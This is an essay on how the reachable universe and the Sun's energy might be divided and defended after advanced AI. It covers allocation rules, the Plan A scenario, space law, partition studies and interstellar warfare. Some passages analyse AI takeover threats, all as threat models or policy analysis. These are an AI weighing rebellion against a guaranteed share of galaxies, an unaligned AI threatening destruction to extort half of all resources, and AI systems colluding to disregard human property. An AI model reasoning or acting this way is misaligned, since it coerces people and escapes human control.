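Distance in space can protect groups from each other in many ways that a border on Earth can't. Smoke doesn't cross a vacuum, and an army travelling at half the speed of light would take about five million years to arrive from Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy. People also want different parts of the universe, which makes bargains easier. Suppose a traditional community values the Earth at 100 and everything else at 1, while a group that wants to create as many happy minds as possible values the Earth at 1 and everything else at 100.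 Splitting both equally gives each group 50.5, but each gets 100 if the community takes the Earth and the other group takes the rest.

Each side needs something to trade before it can make that bargain, so someone first has to decide who gets what, when they get it and whether they may sell it.

### Rules for dividing what nobody owns

A first come, first served rule needs the least agreement beforehand, but over long distances it mostly rewards speed rather than an early start. If one ship leaves at 99% of the speed of light and a rival follows ten years later at 99.9%, the rival overtakes it after about 1,100 light-years, roughly a hundredth of the way across the Milky Way. Each group therefore has a reason to burn fuel for a little more speed, and the race could waste much of what they are competing for. The rule also gives nothing to people who can't afford a ship.

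Countries have already argued on a small scale about dividing up space. A satellite about 36,000 kilometres above the equator stays over the same spot on the ground, which is useful for broadcasting. There is only one ring of these positions, and satellites too close together interfere with each other's signals. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, mostly gave positions to whoever applied first. In 1976 a group of equatorial countries claimed the parts of the ring above their own territory, but nobody else accepted this. In 1988 the agency's members agreed to reserve at least one position for every country for some services. Around the same time Tonga, with about 100,000 people, applied for 16 positions. It dropped many of them after other operators objected, and leased some of the rest to foreign companies.

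Equal shares per person seem fairer, but the rule has to say who counts as a person and on what date. If a group with 1% of the population doubled ten times before that date, by having children or copying digital minds, and nobody else grew, it would hold 91% of the shares. Counting all copies of somebody as one person would prevent groups from gaining shares by copying. Setting the date in the past would prevent them from gaining shares by either method, but people born later would depend on what their parents pass on.

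Equal shares also have to be equal in value. A ship sent to one of the farthest reachable galaxies would arrive after the expansion of the universe had carried Earth out of reach, so the crew could never come home. Many people would want a nearer galaxy, while someone who only wanted room for more minds might not care. An auction can account for these different preferences if everyone starts with the same number of tokens. One bidder could then spend all 100 of hers on a nearby galaxy, and another could buy five distant ones for 20 each.

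Groups with the most money or the strongest armies may refuse equal shares. Suppose two blocs would each have an even chance of winning a war for everything, and the war would destroy a tenth of the prize. Each bloc can expect 45% from fighting, so it should accept any peaceful share above that. Dividing territory according to power is therefore easier to agree on than a division that ignores power. But a bloc that raises its chance of winning to 60% before the talks can hold out for 54%, so both have a reason to arm in the years before.

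Finally, the parties can agree to divide only part of the universe now. Waiting to divide the rest would lose little. A ship leaving today at nearly the speed of light could reach galaxies that are now within about 16 billion light-years, and this limit shrinks by one light-year a year. The reachable volume therefore shrinks by about three parts in 16 billion each year. A thousand-year wait would lose about 750 of the 4 billion reachable galaxies.

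However, somebody has to keep squatters out of the undivided part during those thousand years. The groups that did well in the first round may also use their gains to dominate the second.

### Plan A

The forecasting group AI Futures Project combines several of these rules in *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario published in July 2026. Ryan Greenblatt, Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors present it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence, which nobody builds until 2040.

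Only the epilogue and a supplement on space governance discuss how to divide space. Scott Alexander, who wrote small parts of the scenario, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the group took this material out of the main text because it worried that a discussion of which auction to use for galaxies would put off policymakers in Washington.

In the epilogue of the AI Futures Project's scenario, people receive claims on space that they can sell. One reader described each person's claim as covering about a ten-billionth of the light cone, the region that ships leaving now could ever reach. With 4 billion reachable galaxies, that is two fifths of a galaxy each. Because people can exchange the claims for assets on Earth, the wealth they had before advanced AI shapes who controls space. Some people buy others' galaxies, and those who sell are still very rich by the standards of 2026.

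The epilogue also describes a plan to give 10% of resources to people who have behaved altruistically. It would be hard to exclude people who only want the reward, because a large donation is weaker evidence of generosity once everyone knows that donors will receive galaxies.

The supplement considers releasing space in stages, with 10% of resources now, another 10% in a century, another 10% in a millennium, and so on. A critic of the epilogue would divide it by distance instead, allocating everything within 1,000 light-years of the Sun now and leaving each later shell of 1,000 light-years to some future competition or civic process. The supplement's first stage would allocate 400 million of 4 billion galaxies, while the critic's would allocate roughly ten million stars, a tiny part of one galaxy. The critic's version would leave almost everything to later rounds, and people could correct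 mistakes between them.

Slavery and torture are forbidden in every territory. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) describes one proposal from the supplement, which would enforce property rights by putting an AI guard on every ship that leaves to settle another star. The same guards could enforce the bans on slavery and torture.

Someone still has to define torture. One question in the supplement is whether a painful experience might be acceptable if a very good life requires it. A marathon runner chooses hours of pain, and few people would want a guard to stop her. It is harder to say what a guard should do about a religious order whose members consent to severe punishments, or about a simulated mind that its owner designed to consent. According to the supplement, superintelligent AI may have to work out the exact limits.

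One reader asked why the delegates wouldn't have AI systems settle the rest of moral philosophy before signing a treaty, if the systems could settle that question. One of the scenario's authors replied that handing most of this over to AI would probably be right, and that the group had sketched concrete answers to show what they might look like. He also conceded that AI systems may not become good at philosophy by default, and wished the group had thought about this more carefully. This matters because a division of the universe is hard to reverse, and delegates who can't judge philosophical arguments themselves might not notice that their AI advisers are bad at philosophy.

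### Whether people may sell their share

The critic who suggested the shells objects most strongly to letting people sell their claims. A mind needs usable energy to keep running, and a thousand galaxies hold about a thousand times as much of it as one. On this view, people who sold their claims, or had fewer to begin with, would die a thousand times sooner because of how wealth happened to be distributed in one decade.

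The objection is hard to judge because the numbers are so strange. If the stars of a large galaxy release about 10⁵⁵ joules over their lifetimes, and a person uses 10 kilowatts, roughly what an American uses now, one galaxy could supply that person for about 3 × 10⁴³ years. The owner of a thousand galaxies could live for 3 × 10⁴⁶ years. Someone who values every additional good year as much as the one before should find this difference appalling, while someone who expects to have done everything worth doing within the first trillion years may not care.

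A ban on sales would stop people from giving up their shares cheaply. The critic would also forbid owners to pledge shares as collateral or lease them for a thousand years, since either could be a sale in disguise. Many countries forbid people to sell their organs, and nobody may sell themselves into slavery, even willingly. Russia allowed sales in the early 1990s, when it gave its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies. Many people sold theirs for little, and within a decade a few owners controlled much of Russian industry.

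Some readers of the AI Futures Project's scenario doubted that most people would sell their tickets, because there wouldn't be enough money on Earth to persuade them. A rough calculation supports this. Suppose the richest 1% own half of all wealth on Earth and spend all of it on the other 99%'s tickets. The 99% own the other half, so selling would on average double their wealth, which is a poor price for two fifths of a galaxy each.

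But some sellers would be poorer than average. A family in debt might accept almost any offer, and if only one in ten people sold, the buyers could offer each of them ten times as much. Plan A would make desperate sales rare, because its citizens receive a yearly dividend that reaches $1.6 million per person in 2035, adjusted for falling prices. In a division without that dividend, the poorest people would have the strongest reason to sell, much as they did in Russia.

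A complete ban on sales would also hurt the traditional community that values the Earth at 100 and everything else at 1. It gains almost nothing from its galaxies, and under a ban it couldn't trade them for a guarantee of clean air at home. The supplement discusses making people wait before they can sell, and describes even this as somewhat paternalistic. A designer could combine the two approaches by letting people sell nine tenths of their share after a waiting period and making the last tenth inalienable. For someone who starts with two fifths of a galaxy, that tenth would still contain about 4 billion stars, assuming 100 billion stars per galaxy.

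Expectations about how space will be divided can also affect behaviour today. Landymore (2026), in *Least Delusional AI Investor Said He's Saving Money to Buy Entire Galaxies*, reports that the investor Leopold Aschenbrenner said he was saving to buy galaxies. If many people expect that their wealth when superintelligence arrives will fix their position forever, they have a reason to take reckless bets and resist safety measures that might delay their profits. The supplement warns of a similar danger in dividing space by bargaining power, since people would spend the most dangerous years competing for position. A firm promise of equal, inalienable shares would weaken this motive if people believed it.

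### Territories for dictators and dogmatists

Dividing space among governments instead of individuals could make some dictatorships permanent. China has about 17% of the world's people. If its government received 17% of the reachable universe and could rule it without outside interference, one ruler could eventually have power over more people than have ever lived, by dozens of orders of magnitude. Giving the shares to individuals would help only if the ruler couldn't confiscate them, and a government that can already seize its citizens' property presumably could.

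Dogmatic communities raise a similar worry even if every member joins freely. One reader of Plan A was unwilling to hand large parts of the universe to religious fundamentalists and secular fanatics, and thought bans on slavery and torture would prevent only the worst outcomes. A community could obey both bans and still waste nearly all the good its territory might have contained.

Defenders of the plan usually reply that the alternative is worse. Europeans fought for generations over which religion should rule, and agreeing to leave each other alone worked better than most other settlements they tried. One defender also expected dogmatic settlers to change their views within a few hundred years, or a few thousand at most, which is a short time for a society that may last trillions of years.

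Past dogmas changed partly because parents couldn't fully control what their children came to believe. AI may remove that limit. A believer could tell an AI assistant to keep him faithful for life, and his neighbours might do the same to show they were just as devout, so a creed could become entrenched without anyone planning it. If 2% of a community abandoned its creed each century, half would have left within about 3,500 years. If AI assistants cut that rate to one in a million per century, the same change would take about 70 million years.

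Two remedies came up in the discussion. One is a right to leave every territory. A resident whose closest alternative is a million light-years away can leave only by giving up everyone she knows, so this right would require somewhere different within a reasonable distance of each territory. The other is a rule that nobody may make a permanent commitment without understanding what they are giving up. This would allow a considered vow, but whoever enforces the rule would have to decide what counts as understanding.

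Groups could also bargain over what happens inside a territory. People who can't bear the thought of torture anywhere might sell a galaxy more cheaply to a buyer who accepts an audit that proves nobody suffers there and reveals nothing else. The buyer gets a discount for giving up something he may never have wanted to do, and the seller gets some protection against a harm that would trouble her even outside her own territory. A buyer who does want to torture people would refuse the deal, so such audits can't replace a universal ban.

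### Whether the claims would survive

All these rules assume that a claim to a galaxy will still hold after superintelligence exists. The LessWrong essay *On Owning Galaxies* calls this assumption a failure of imagination and argues that property rights rest on power. A landowner keeps his land because courts and police will remove a trespasser, but they could not remove a superintelligence. A sufficiently persuasive AI might not need force, since it could talk people into giving their property away.

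One commenter on *On Owning Galaxies* agreed that a misaligned AI would leave everyone with nothing, but thought property could survive in other cases. The essay seems to assume that an aligned AI would care so much about humanity that it would redistribute all wealth. The commenter thought such an AI would be very hard to build and that companies have no reason to try. AI systems might instead stay aligned roughly as they are now, following their company's specification as the company intended it. If that specification tells them to obey national law, they will respect ownership because the law protects it.

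The survival of property then depends on what developers put into the specification and who can change it later. The law can also change. Legislatures can tax galaxies as well as land, and citizens who no longer accept that the rich earned their fortunes may vote for redistribution. So even if AI systems obey the law perfectly, owning shares today is weak evidence of who will own anything in a thousand years.

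Having many AI systems might not make human owners safer. The systems could find it useful to respect one another's property while ignoring human property, as European settlers in North America often enforced land titles among themselves on land they had taken from its inhabitants. Human claims would be more secure if the same rules also protected AI systems' property, because an AI that weakened the rules would put its own holdings at risk. This works only while the systems can't agree to exclude people from the rules' protection.

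### One Sun

Galaxies are plentiful, but everyone who wants to stay near the Earth has to share one star. The Sun gives off 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, about 19 trillion times the roughly 2 × 10¹³ watts that humanity uses. The research group Forethought warns in *How to Make the Future Better* that a country could turn a temporary lead into a permanent one by seizing unowned resources in the Solar System.

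Jordan Stone's *3 stages of competition for the long term future* treats the Solar System as the middle stage of a contest that begins on Earth and ends among the stars. This stage is largely a contest over a Dyson swarm, because the Sun holds nearly all the Solar System's mass and energy. A country might get ahead because it already had mines and factories in space, or because its rivals were too busy surviving on Earth to invest. It might also spend far more than anyone else was willing to, or build quietly until others could no longer catch up.

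A simple model shows how much a head start matters. Suppose a country's solar collectors produce 2 × 10¹³ watts, as much as humanity uses now, and the country uses this power to build more collectors, doubling its output every year. Alone, it would capture all the Sun's power in 44 years. Suppose a rival starts from the same size some years later and grows at the same rate, until together they use all the sunlight.

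| Leader's head start | Leader's final share | Rival's final share | Rival's power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 67% | 33% | 1.3 × 10²⁶ W |
| 2 years | 80% | 20% | 7.6 × 10²⁵ W |
| 5 years | 97% | 3% | 1.2 × 10²⁵ W |
| 10 years | 99.9% | 0.1% | 3.7 × 10²³ W |

The late rival gets a small share of the energy, but a large amount in absolute terms. Even a tenth of a percent of the Sun's output is more than 18 billion times the power that humanity uses today. Arriving late therefore barely reduces the rival's ability to give its people a comfortable life, but it may leave the rival unable to defend itself against the leader.

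The leader's swarm doubles every twelve months, so after five years it is 32 times its original size. A rival that wanted to match it at once would have to start with 32 times the leader's first investment, and after ten years with 1,024 times. Better technology lets a rival catch up with a smaller investment by growing faster. A rival that starts five years late can still draw level by the time the Sun is fully used, about forty years after the leader began, if it doubles its swarm every ten and a half months.

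For the same reason, the contest on Earth may matter more than the one in space. A commenter on Stone's post wrote that if he controlled a swarm with human-level AI while somebody on Earth had a superintelligence, he would fear the superintelligence but not Earth's economic power. If the side with the best AI would win in space anyway, the middle stage of Stone's contest would have little effect on the outcome, and a treaty on sunlight would come too late to change it.

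A territory's distance from the Sun also matters, because collectors close to the Sun block light that would otherwise reach those farther out. Closer collectors also need less material, since a square metre at 0.3 AU receives 11 times as much sunlight as one at the Earth's distance. A group whose collectors at 0.3 AU cover 90% of the sky as seen from the Sun leaves at most 10% of the light for everyone else. The others would also receive the group's waste heat, but they could turn much less of it into useful work.

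Equal limits on the size of each group's swarm of solar collectors wouldn't produce equal shares of sunlight. Suppose two groups may each cover half of the sky around the Sun, one swarm orbits inside the other, and their gaps line up only by chance. The inner swarm catches 50% of the light. The outer swarm catches half of the rest, or 25% of the total, and the last 25% escapes. Dividing the sky into fixed sectors doesn't work either, because an orbiting collector passes through one sector after another.

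The groups could instead sign a treaty to build one swarm together, meter its output and send each member its share of the electricity. Metered electricity is a private good, so this would solve the problem of division. But the swarm would need a single management that could cut off any member, so groups that separated because they couldn't agree on a government would have to trust a shared power company. A group that couldn't accept this could leave for another star, but the nearest is 4.2 light-years away, a journey of 42 years at a tenth of the speed of light.

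### What the law allows today

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which more than 110 countries have joined, rules out most of these divisions for now. Article II bars countries from appropriating space, including the Moon and other celestial bodies, by claiming sovereignty, by use or occupation, or by any other means. Private companies can't get around this ban simply by settling there themselves, because each country must authorise and supervise what its companies do in space. A country keeps jurisdiction over the objects it launches and the people on board, so a base on Mars would fall under the law of the country that registered it, but nobody would own the ground beneath it.

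The Outer Space Treaty does not say clearly who owns material extracted in space. The United States passed a law in 2015 that lets its citizens own and sell resources they extract there, but disclaims sovereignty over the places the resources come from. Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan have since passed similar laws. Defenders of these laws compare mining to fishing on the high seas, where a crew owns its catch but not the water. The comparison works well for a few tonnes of lunar ice but less well for an entire asteroid, because taking one apart leaves nothing for anyone else to use.

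The Artemis Accords, a set of principles that the United States launched in 2020, state that extracting resources is not in itself national appropriation. They also provide for "safety zones" around a country's operations, where others should avoid harmful interference. A critic might call such a zone a territorial claim under another name, especially if it covers one of the few craters with ice. According to Open Lunar Foundation's *Lunar Takes #2*, 76 countries have signed the accords and 13 countries have joined the International Lunar Research Station, a rival project led by China and Russia. Only five countries have landed on the Moon.

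Under the Outer Space Treaty, a country could put solar collectors around the Sun and keep ownership of them, but it could not claim the orbit or the sunlight. The treaty also requires countries to have due regard for one another's interests. This might give a country grounds to object if another shaded its satellites, but no court has ruled on anything like this. In practice, the law is closest to first come, first served, except that the first to arrive can use a place without owning it.

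A government that wants more than the treaty allows can also leave it with a year's notice. Smith (2026), in *Trump Issues “American Declaration of Freedom in Space”*, reports that on 3 November 2026 the US president asserted American aspirations to settle the Solar System and beyond. That aspiration is compatible with the treaty, since people can live somewhere their country doesn't own. But settlers who spend decades building a town usually want title to the land, and their government may then have to choose between granting it and complying with Article II.

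### A future off Earth for AI systems

In 2026, people also proposed offering AI systems a future of their own away from Earth. This reverses the idea of a reserve, since the machines would leave and people would stay. AI systems would lose less by moving than people would, because they need no air or soil, and sunlight is stronger and steadier in space than on the ground.

Plan A makes a related proposal to reward misaligned AI systems that cooperate with people, for instance by admitting that their aims differ from what their developers intended. When a reader asked whether aligned systems would get nothing, one of its authors replied that people should reward those too, partly because many systems will fall between aligned and misaligned. The same reader noticed that in both of the scenario's examples, the benefit went to somebody other than the AI that made the choice. A territory would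 be a more direct reward for a system that wants resources for itself.

Suppose an AI has a 5% chance of seizing everything if it rebels, and gets nothing if it fails. If it values resources in proportion to their amount, any guaranteed share above 5% is better for it than rebelling. Offering it 10% of the distant galaxies would be enough, and people who mostly care about the Earth would hardly notice the loss. The share needed rises as the AI gets stronger, since one with an even chance of winning would want more than half. People would do best to make the offer early, while the AI is still weak.

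An early offer of territory is hard for either side to believe. People would be promising to hand over galaxies decades later, when they might no longer need the AI's cooperation, and the AI would be promising to keep its distance once it could do as it liked. Recording the promise in law would help a little, as would keeping smaller promises to AI systems first. Territory near the Sun would also be risky to offer, because an AI there could come to control the light that reaches the Earth. People would have good reason to offer it another star and to watch what it did on the way there.

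## Defending a territory against its neighbours

A border keeps out only the people who choose to respect it and those its owners can stop. Customs officers can turn back a smuggler, for example, but they cannot stop an army. A group can run good schools whatever its neighbours do, but its safety from attack depends on what they build. A small militia may be enough if they build tractors, but it would be useless if they built bombers.

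Arming can put a territory in more danger, because most weapons work for attack as well as defence. Suppose an enclave buys missiles to deter an invasion. Its neighbour sees that the missiles could reach its cities and buys more of its own, which leaves the enclave less safe than before. Political scientists call this the security dilemma. Both sides can end up poorer and in more danger even if neither wanted a war.

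### How long a defensive advantage lasts

The offence-defence balance compares the resources an attacker needs to take a territory with those the defender needs to hold it. If ten units of attacking strength match one unit of defence, the defender has a tenfold advantage. A setting is defence-dominant when this advantage is large. New weapons can change the balance quickly. The land walls of Constantinople kept besiegers out for about a thousand years, until Ottoman cannon breached them in 1453.

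A simple model treats war as a contest in which each side's chance of winning is its share of the total strength. Suppose the enclave has strength E, its neighbour has strength N, and each unit of defence counts for d units of attack. The enclave's chance of holding its territory is then dE/(dE + N). If the two are equally strong and defence has no advantage (d = 1), the chance is 50%. A tenfold advantage (d = 10) raises it to 10/11, or 91%, but even then the enclave's chance of surviving five such wars is only 62%.

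In the earlier example, a country without AI grew by 2% a year and its neighbour by 20%. If they start equal and spend the same fraction of their income on their armies, the neighbour's relative strength grows by about 17.6% a year (1.20/1.02 ≈ 1.176).

| Years | Neighbour's relative strength | Chance of holding, d = 1 | d = 10 | d = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% | 91% | 99% |
| 10 | 5 | 16% | 66% | 95% |
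| 20 | 26 | 4% | 28% | 79% |
| 30 | 131 | 1% | 7% | 43% |

A tenfold advantage lasts about 14 years, by which time the neighbour has become ten times as strong and the odds are even. Every further factor of ten adds another 14 years, so even a thousandfold advantage lasts little more than 42. Tripling the military budget adds less than seven. If new weapons also reduce the advantage by 5% a year, a tenfold advantage lasts only 11 years.

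The neighbour may attack well before its chance of success reaches 50%. Suppose it values the territory at 10 and must spend 3 to attack. Attacking is worthwhile once the chance of success passes 30%, which happens after about nine years. If it valued the territory at only 2, the same attack would never be worthwhile, even if success were certain.

The model exaggerates the danger by assuming that the neighbour commits all its strength. Large countries often commit only part of theirs. The United States, for example, failed to defeat North Vietnam despite having a vastly bigger economy. But a gap that grows by a sixth every year will soon outweigh any fixed advantage the defender has.

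### What partitions on Earth have achieved

The main evidence on whether a new border makes people safer comes from civil wars. Kaufmann argued in *Possible and Impossible Solutions to Ethnic Civil Wars* (1996) that hostile ethnic groups stop fighting for good only when they live apart in areas they can defend. In his view, war hardens ethnic identities, and people can't easily hide which group they belong to. A minority scattered among its enemies therefore has reason to arm, which gives those enemies reason to strike first. He argued that sharing power doesn't reduce this fear because the groups remain mixed together, while separation removes much of it, along with many of the opportunities to attack.

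Kaufmann wanted other countries to protect people while they moved, and he thought a border that left the groups mixed would not reduce the killing. In *When All Else Fails*, he recommended separation only for the most extreme cases.

Sambanis (2000), in *Partition as a Solution to Ethnic War*, tested the idea on 125 civil wars fought since 1944, of which 21 led to partition. Within two years, war had resumed or never stopped in 5 of the 21 partitions (24%) and in 27 of the other 104 cases (26%). Without the eight of those 104 wars that were still going on, the second figure falls to 20%. After ten years, war had resumed in 5 of 11 partitions and 24 of 70 other cases, but with so few partitions the difference could easily be due to chance.

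This comparison may be unfair to partition, because partition tends to follow the bloodiest wars. Sambanis therefore adjusted for the number of people killed or displaced, the length of the war, how it ended, and the country's income and ethnic mix, and still found no clear effect of partition.

Thomas Chapman and Philip Roeder, by contrast, found in 2007 that partition helps to keep the peace when it creates an internationally recognised state. Their data covered 72 ethnic wars and seven such partitions, of which only the partition of Palestine had failed.

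With seven cases, a decision about one can change the answer. In *What's in a Line?* (2009), Sambanis and Schulhofer-Wohl disputed how Chapman and Roeder had treated Croatia, which broke away from Yugoslavia in 1991 and then fought Serbs who wanted to break away from Croatia. Chapman and Roeder had dated the partition to the end of the war with the Serbs, in 1995, so that war counted against leaving a country whole and the peace that followed counted in favour of partition. Moving the partition to 1991 cut its estimated effect by 44%. In a separate test that counted only a return to full-scale war, partition had no reliable effect even in the original data.

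Sambanis and Schulhofer-Wohl then assembled their own list of 145 civil wars between 1945 and 1999, including 12 clear partitions and 10 doubtful ones. Partition again made no reliable difference to whether war returned. When they matched the clear partitions with similar wars that ended without partition, peace was 33 percentage points less likely after partition, but this result fell just short of statistical significance. Higher incomes and faster growth after the war were better predictors of peace. They concede that there are too few cases to settle the question.

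Defenders of partition reply that most real partitions were incomplete. Johnson (2008), in *Partitioning to Peace*, measured how fully each partition between 1945 and 2004 separated the warring groups. Where the separation was complete, neither war nor lesser violence returned for at least five years. He reports that these cases also did better than ethnic wars that ended in other ways, but Sambanis and Schulhofer-Wohl object that he compared complete partitions only with incomplete ones. Five years is also a short test. Eritrea's war of independence from Ethiopia ended in 1991, and the two countries went to war again over their border in 1998.

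Complete separation usually means driving people from their homes, so even if Johnson is right, securing peace this way does terrible harm. All these studies leave out peaceful partitions, such as Czechoslovakia's in 1993, and a group that leaves with its neighbours' consent may have much better prospects.

### Why some of the borders held

In several of the successful cases, something besides the border kept the two sides apart. Pakistan and Bangladesh have not fought since 1971, but India lies between them. Russian troops protect Abkhazia from Georgia.

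In Cyprus, the partition of 1964 left Greek and Turkish Cypriots living close together, but violence between them mostly stopped because Turkey threatened to invade if anyone attacked the Turkish side. The peace ended in 1974, when officers from Greece staged a coup and Turkey invaded. Sambanis and Schulhofer-Wohl take this as evidence that outside powers mattered more than how mixed the population was.

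Nagorno-Karabakh, one of their 12 clear partitions, shows what can happen when a neighbour grows faster. Armenians won control of the territory from Azerbaijan in 1994. Azerbaijan then grew rich on oil and spent several times as much as Armenia on its armed forces. It retook much of the land in 2020. Russia sent peacekeepers to protect the rest, but they did not stop Azerbaijan from seizing it in one day in September 2023. More than 100,000 Armenians, almost the entire population, fled.

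The route of a border also affects the risk of military intervention by neighbours. Colonial powers drew many African borders through the homelands of ethnic groups, and the economist Stelios Michalopoulos and a co-author found that neighbouring countries intervene militarily far more often in those homelands than in others. If an enclave's border leaves some of its people on the other side, both governments have a reason to interfere.

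A partition can also affect people far away. In *Separatist Wars, Partition, and World Order*, Fearon (2004) warned that if other countries reward a violent movement with its own state, they encourage other movements to use violence. The rebels in Kosovo, for example, had already seen other countries recognise Bosnia and Croatia. Kaufmann doubted that this matters much, because civil wars do so much harm that few groups would start one merely to copy another group. There is still little good evidence that partitions cause wars in other countries.

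### War between galaxies

Distance in space might give a defender a far larger advantage than any border on Earth. In *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant*, Millidge (2025) imagined a war between the Milky Way and Andromeda. Each galaxy belongs to a civilisation that uses all of the galaxy's energy and has reached the limits of known physics. The attacker has three kinds of weapon.

The first is a laser beam, which gives no warning because nothing travels faster than light. Millidge assumes a power of 10³⁵ watts, enough to blow the Earth apart within a few milliseconds. But Andromeda is 2.5 million light-years away, so attackers there would see a target as it was 2.5 million years earlier, and their beam would take another 2.5 million years to reach it. If a space habitat changed its speed by one kilometre per second just after the light they saw had left it, it could be anywhere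 within 17 light-years of its expected position when the beam arrived. Spread over a circle of that radius, the beam would deliver about 1.3 watts per square metre, a thousandth of the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

*Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, an anonymous review of the physics, argues that Millidge greatly underestimates how much a laser beam spreads. Millidge suggests arrays of lasers thousands of kilometres wide. At a wavelength of a thousandth of a millimetre, an array 3,000 kilometres wide would produce a spot about eight million kilometres across when its beam reached the Milky Way. A spot 300 kilometres wide would need an array half as wide as the distance from the Earth to the Sun. The reviewer thinks Millidge's conclusion may still hold, and weaker beams would, if anything, help the defender.

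Unlike a beam, a projectile can look for its target and steer towards it as it approaches. At 90% of the speed of light, each kilogram carries as much energy as 28 megatons of TNT. But the light from the launch would arrive about 280,000 years before the projectile, so an alert defender could have that long to prepare.

The defender also doesn't have to absorb the projectile's energy. If a laser pushes the projectile sideways at one metre per second when it is a light-year away, it will miss by 35,000 kilometres, nearly three times the width of the Earth. The laser must also blind the projectile or wreck its engines, or the projectile will correct its course. Even so, deflecting it takes far less energy than launching it did.

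Invasion fleets have the hardest task because they must slow down. A ship that brakes from half the speed of light, with exhaust leaving its engines at a tenth of the speed of light, needs about 242 tonnes of fuel for every tonne that arrives. It must also point that exhaust at the defenders, perhaps for thousands of years, which reveals its position. The survivors would then have to build an army from scratch among enemies who already have factories.

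Millidge concludes that conquering a well-prepared galaxy would take more resources than the galaxy is worth, so whoever settles one first will probably keep it. An attacker who hates the defender might not care about the loss, and a civilisation that has only just spread across its galaxy could still fall to a surprise attack.

Millidge's well-prepared defenders get this safety by taking their stars apart for fuel and scattering into billions of habitats that keep changing course at random. People who want a human society on a planet like the Earth can't live this way, so the strongest argument for defence in space barely applies to those who most want a reserve.

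### Planets and stars

A planet can't move out of the way of a projectile. One weighing 3,500 tonnes and travelling at 90% of the speed of light would hit with about 4 × 10²³ joules, a common estimate for the asteroid that killed off the dinosaurs. The Sun gives off that much energy in a thousandth of a second, so a country with a swarm of solar collectors around its star could easily power the launch. If it fired from ten light-years away, the planet's inhabitants would have about thirteen months between seeing the launch and being hit.

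The political scientist Daniel Deudney argued in *Dark Skies* (2020) that expansion into space makes catastrophic war more likely. Long-range nuclear missiles already pass through space. Colonies on other worlds would drift apart politically, and in time biologically, with no government above them to settle their disputes. Any colony able to steer asteroids away from the Earth could also use them to attack it. He therefore recommends postponing colonisation and using space mainly to protect the Earth and control weapons.

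Deudney and Millidge disagree less than they seem to. Deudney mostly discusses young colonies around one star, while Millidge's main case is a war between mature galaxies. Millidge also says that anyone with powerful enough weapons could destroy the Earth without warning, and he thinks defenders have only a slight advantage in wars between neighbouring stars.

The calculation for the laser beam shows why. If two stars are ten light-years apart, each side's view of its target is only 20 years out of date when the beam arrives. In that time, a habitat that can change its speed by one kilometre per second could move off its predicted course by up to about four times the Earth's distance from the Sun. A beam carrying the whole output of a star like the Sun, spread over the circle of possible positions, would deliver about 300 watts per square metre, which people could survive. If the habitat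 could change its speed by only 100 metres per second, the circle would be smaller and the beam would deliver 30,000 watts per square metre, 22 times the sunlight at the Earth.

| Distance between the two sides | Age of the attacker's view when a beam arrives | Planets and other fixed targets | Scattered, moving habitats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two planets of one star | Minutes to hours | Very exposed | Exposed |
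| Two stars 10 light-years apart | 20 years | Very exposed | Slight advantage to the defender |
| Two galaxies 2.5 million light-years apart | 5 million years | Very exposed | Large advantage to the defender |

Fear of retaliation might still keep the peace between exposed neighbours. According to an article in Nautilus, the astrobiologist Charles Cockell argues that mutually assured destruction could work between planets, since one hole in a domed colony could kill thousands. Gwern argues in *Colder Wars* that such deterrence will fail in space and that pre-emptive strikes are almost certain. Deterrence depends largely on whether the victims could strike back and would know whom to blame. A colony with hidden weapons far from its home planet could still retaliate, but only if it could trace a projectile that might have changed course several times.

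All these calculations assume that nobody discovers new physics. A commenter called Lukas argued that unpredictable movement protects distant targets, but he would say only that the chance of attackers having the advantage is below 50%.

### Threats of destruction

A group that could never conquer its neighbours may still be able to ruin them. In an example from *Factors of extortion scenarios*, Alice and Bob have $10,000 each, and Alice can pay $500 to press a button that destroys all of Bob's money. She threatens to press it unless he gives her $1,000. If Bob believes her, he does better to pay. But if he refuses, pressing the button only makes Alice poorer, so she has to convince him beforehand that she would do it anyway.

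Small groups have the most to gain from threatening to destroy everything. Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* considers a split in which unaligned AI has 1% of resources and humans have 99%. The AI could threaten to destroy everything unless it got half. It would gain 49% of all resources if the humans gave in, and lose its 1% if they refused and it carried out the threat. On average, the AI would gain from making the threat if the chance of the humans giving in was above 2%.

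The humans can't copy this strategy. If they threatened to destroy everything unless the AI gave up its 1%, they would be risking their 99% to gain 1%, and the gamble would be worth taking only if the AI were more than 99% likely to give in. This contradicts the assumption that a majority can use any strategy a minority can.

A rational majority would refuse to hand over half unless it thought the threat was at least about 50% likely to be real. A smaller demand can succeed with a less credible threat. If the AI asked for 5, the humans would do better to hand it over once they thought the threat was more than about 5% likely to be real. But giving in encourages others to make the same kind of threat. If ten groups with such a weapon each took 5, the majority would be left with about half of what it started with.

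The majority could instead commit itself never to pay. A group that believed this would have no reason to make the threat. But if both sides committed themselves before learning what the other had done, both would lose everything. It is safer to prevent anyone from getting such a weapon, or to ensure that no weapon can reach everything. If the minority could destroy only a tenth of the majority's holdings, the majority would never pay more than 9.9 to stop it. Partition can therefore protect people from threats as well as from invasion, unless the weapon spreads by itself, like vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space that would expand at nearly the speed of light.

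### What a weak enclave can do

North Korea is a closed society whose neighbour, South Korea, has an economy about sixty times as large. It has survived partly because its artillery, and now its nuclear weapons, could kill enormous numbers of people there. An enclave can therefore arm itself well enough to deter a much richer neighbour, provided its weapons threaten something the neighbour values. But an enclave that can destroy its neighbour's cities gives that neighbour a strong reason to strike first. A neighbour with advanced AI might also find a way to disable the weapons, and the enclave might not know until it tried to use them.

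An alliance of ten equal enclaves is ten times as strong as one. If they all grow at 2% a year, this gives them the same 14 years as a tenfold defensive advantage. But each member gains by letting the others pay for defence, as Olson and Zeckhauser found in NATO, and has to trust the others to defend it. The alliance helps more if some members grow as fast as the neighbour they fear.

A guarantor, a strong power that promises to defend a weak one, can keep pace with the threat when ten weak allies can't. But the enclave then depends on the guarantor's continued interest. Russia, for example, had little desire to fight over Nagorno-Karabakh in 2023, when most of its army was in Ukraine.

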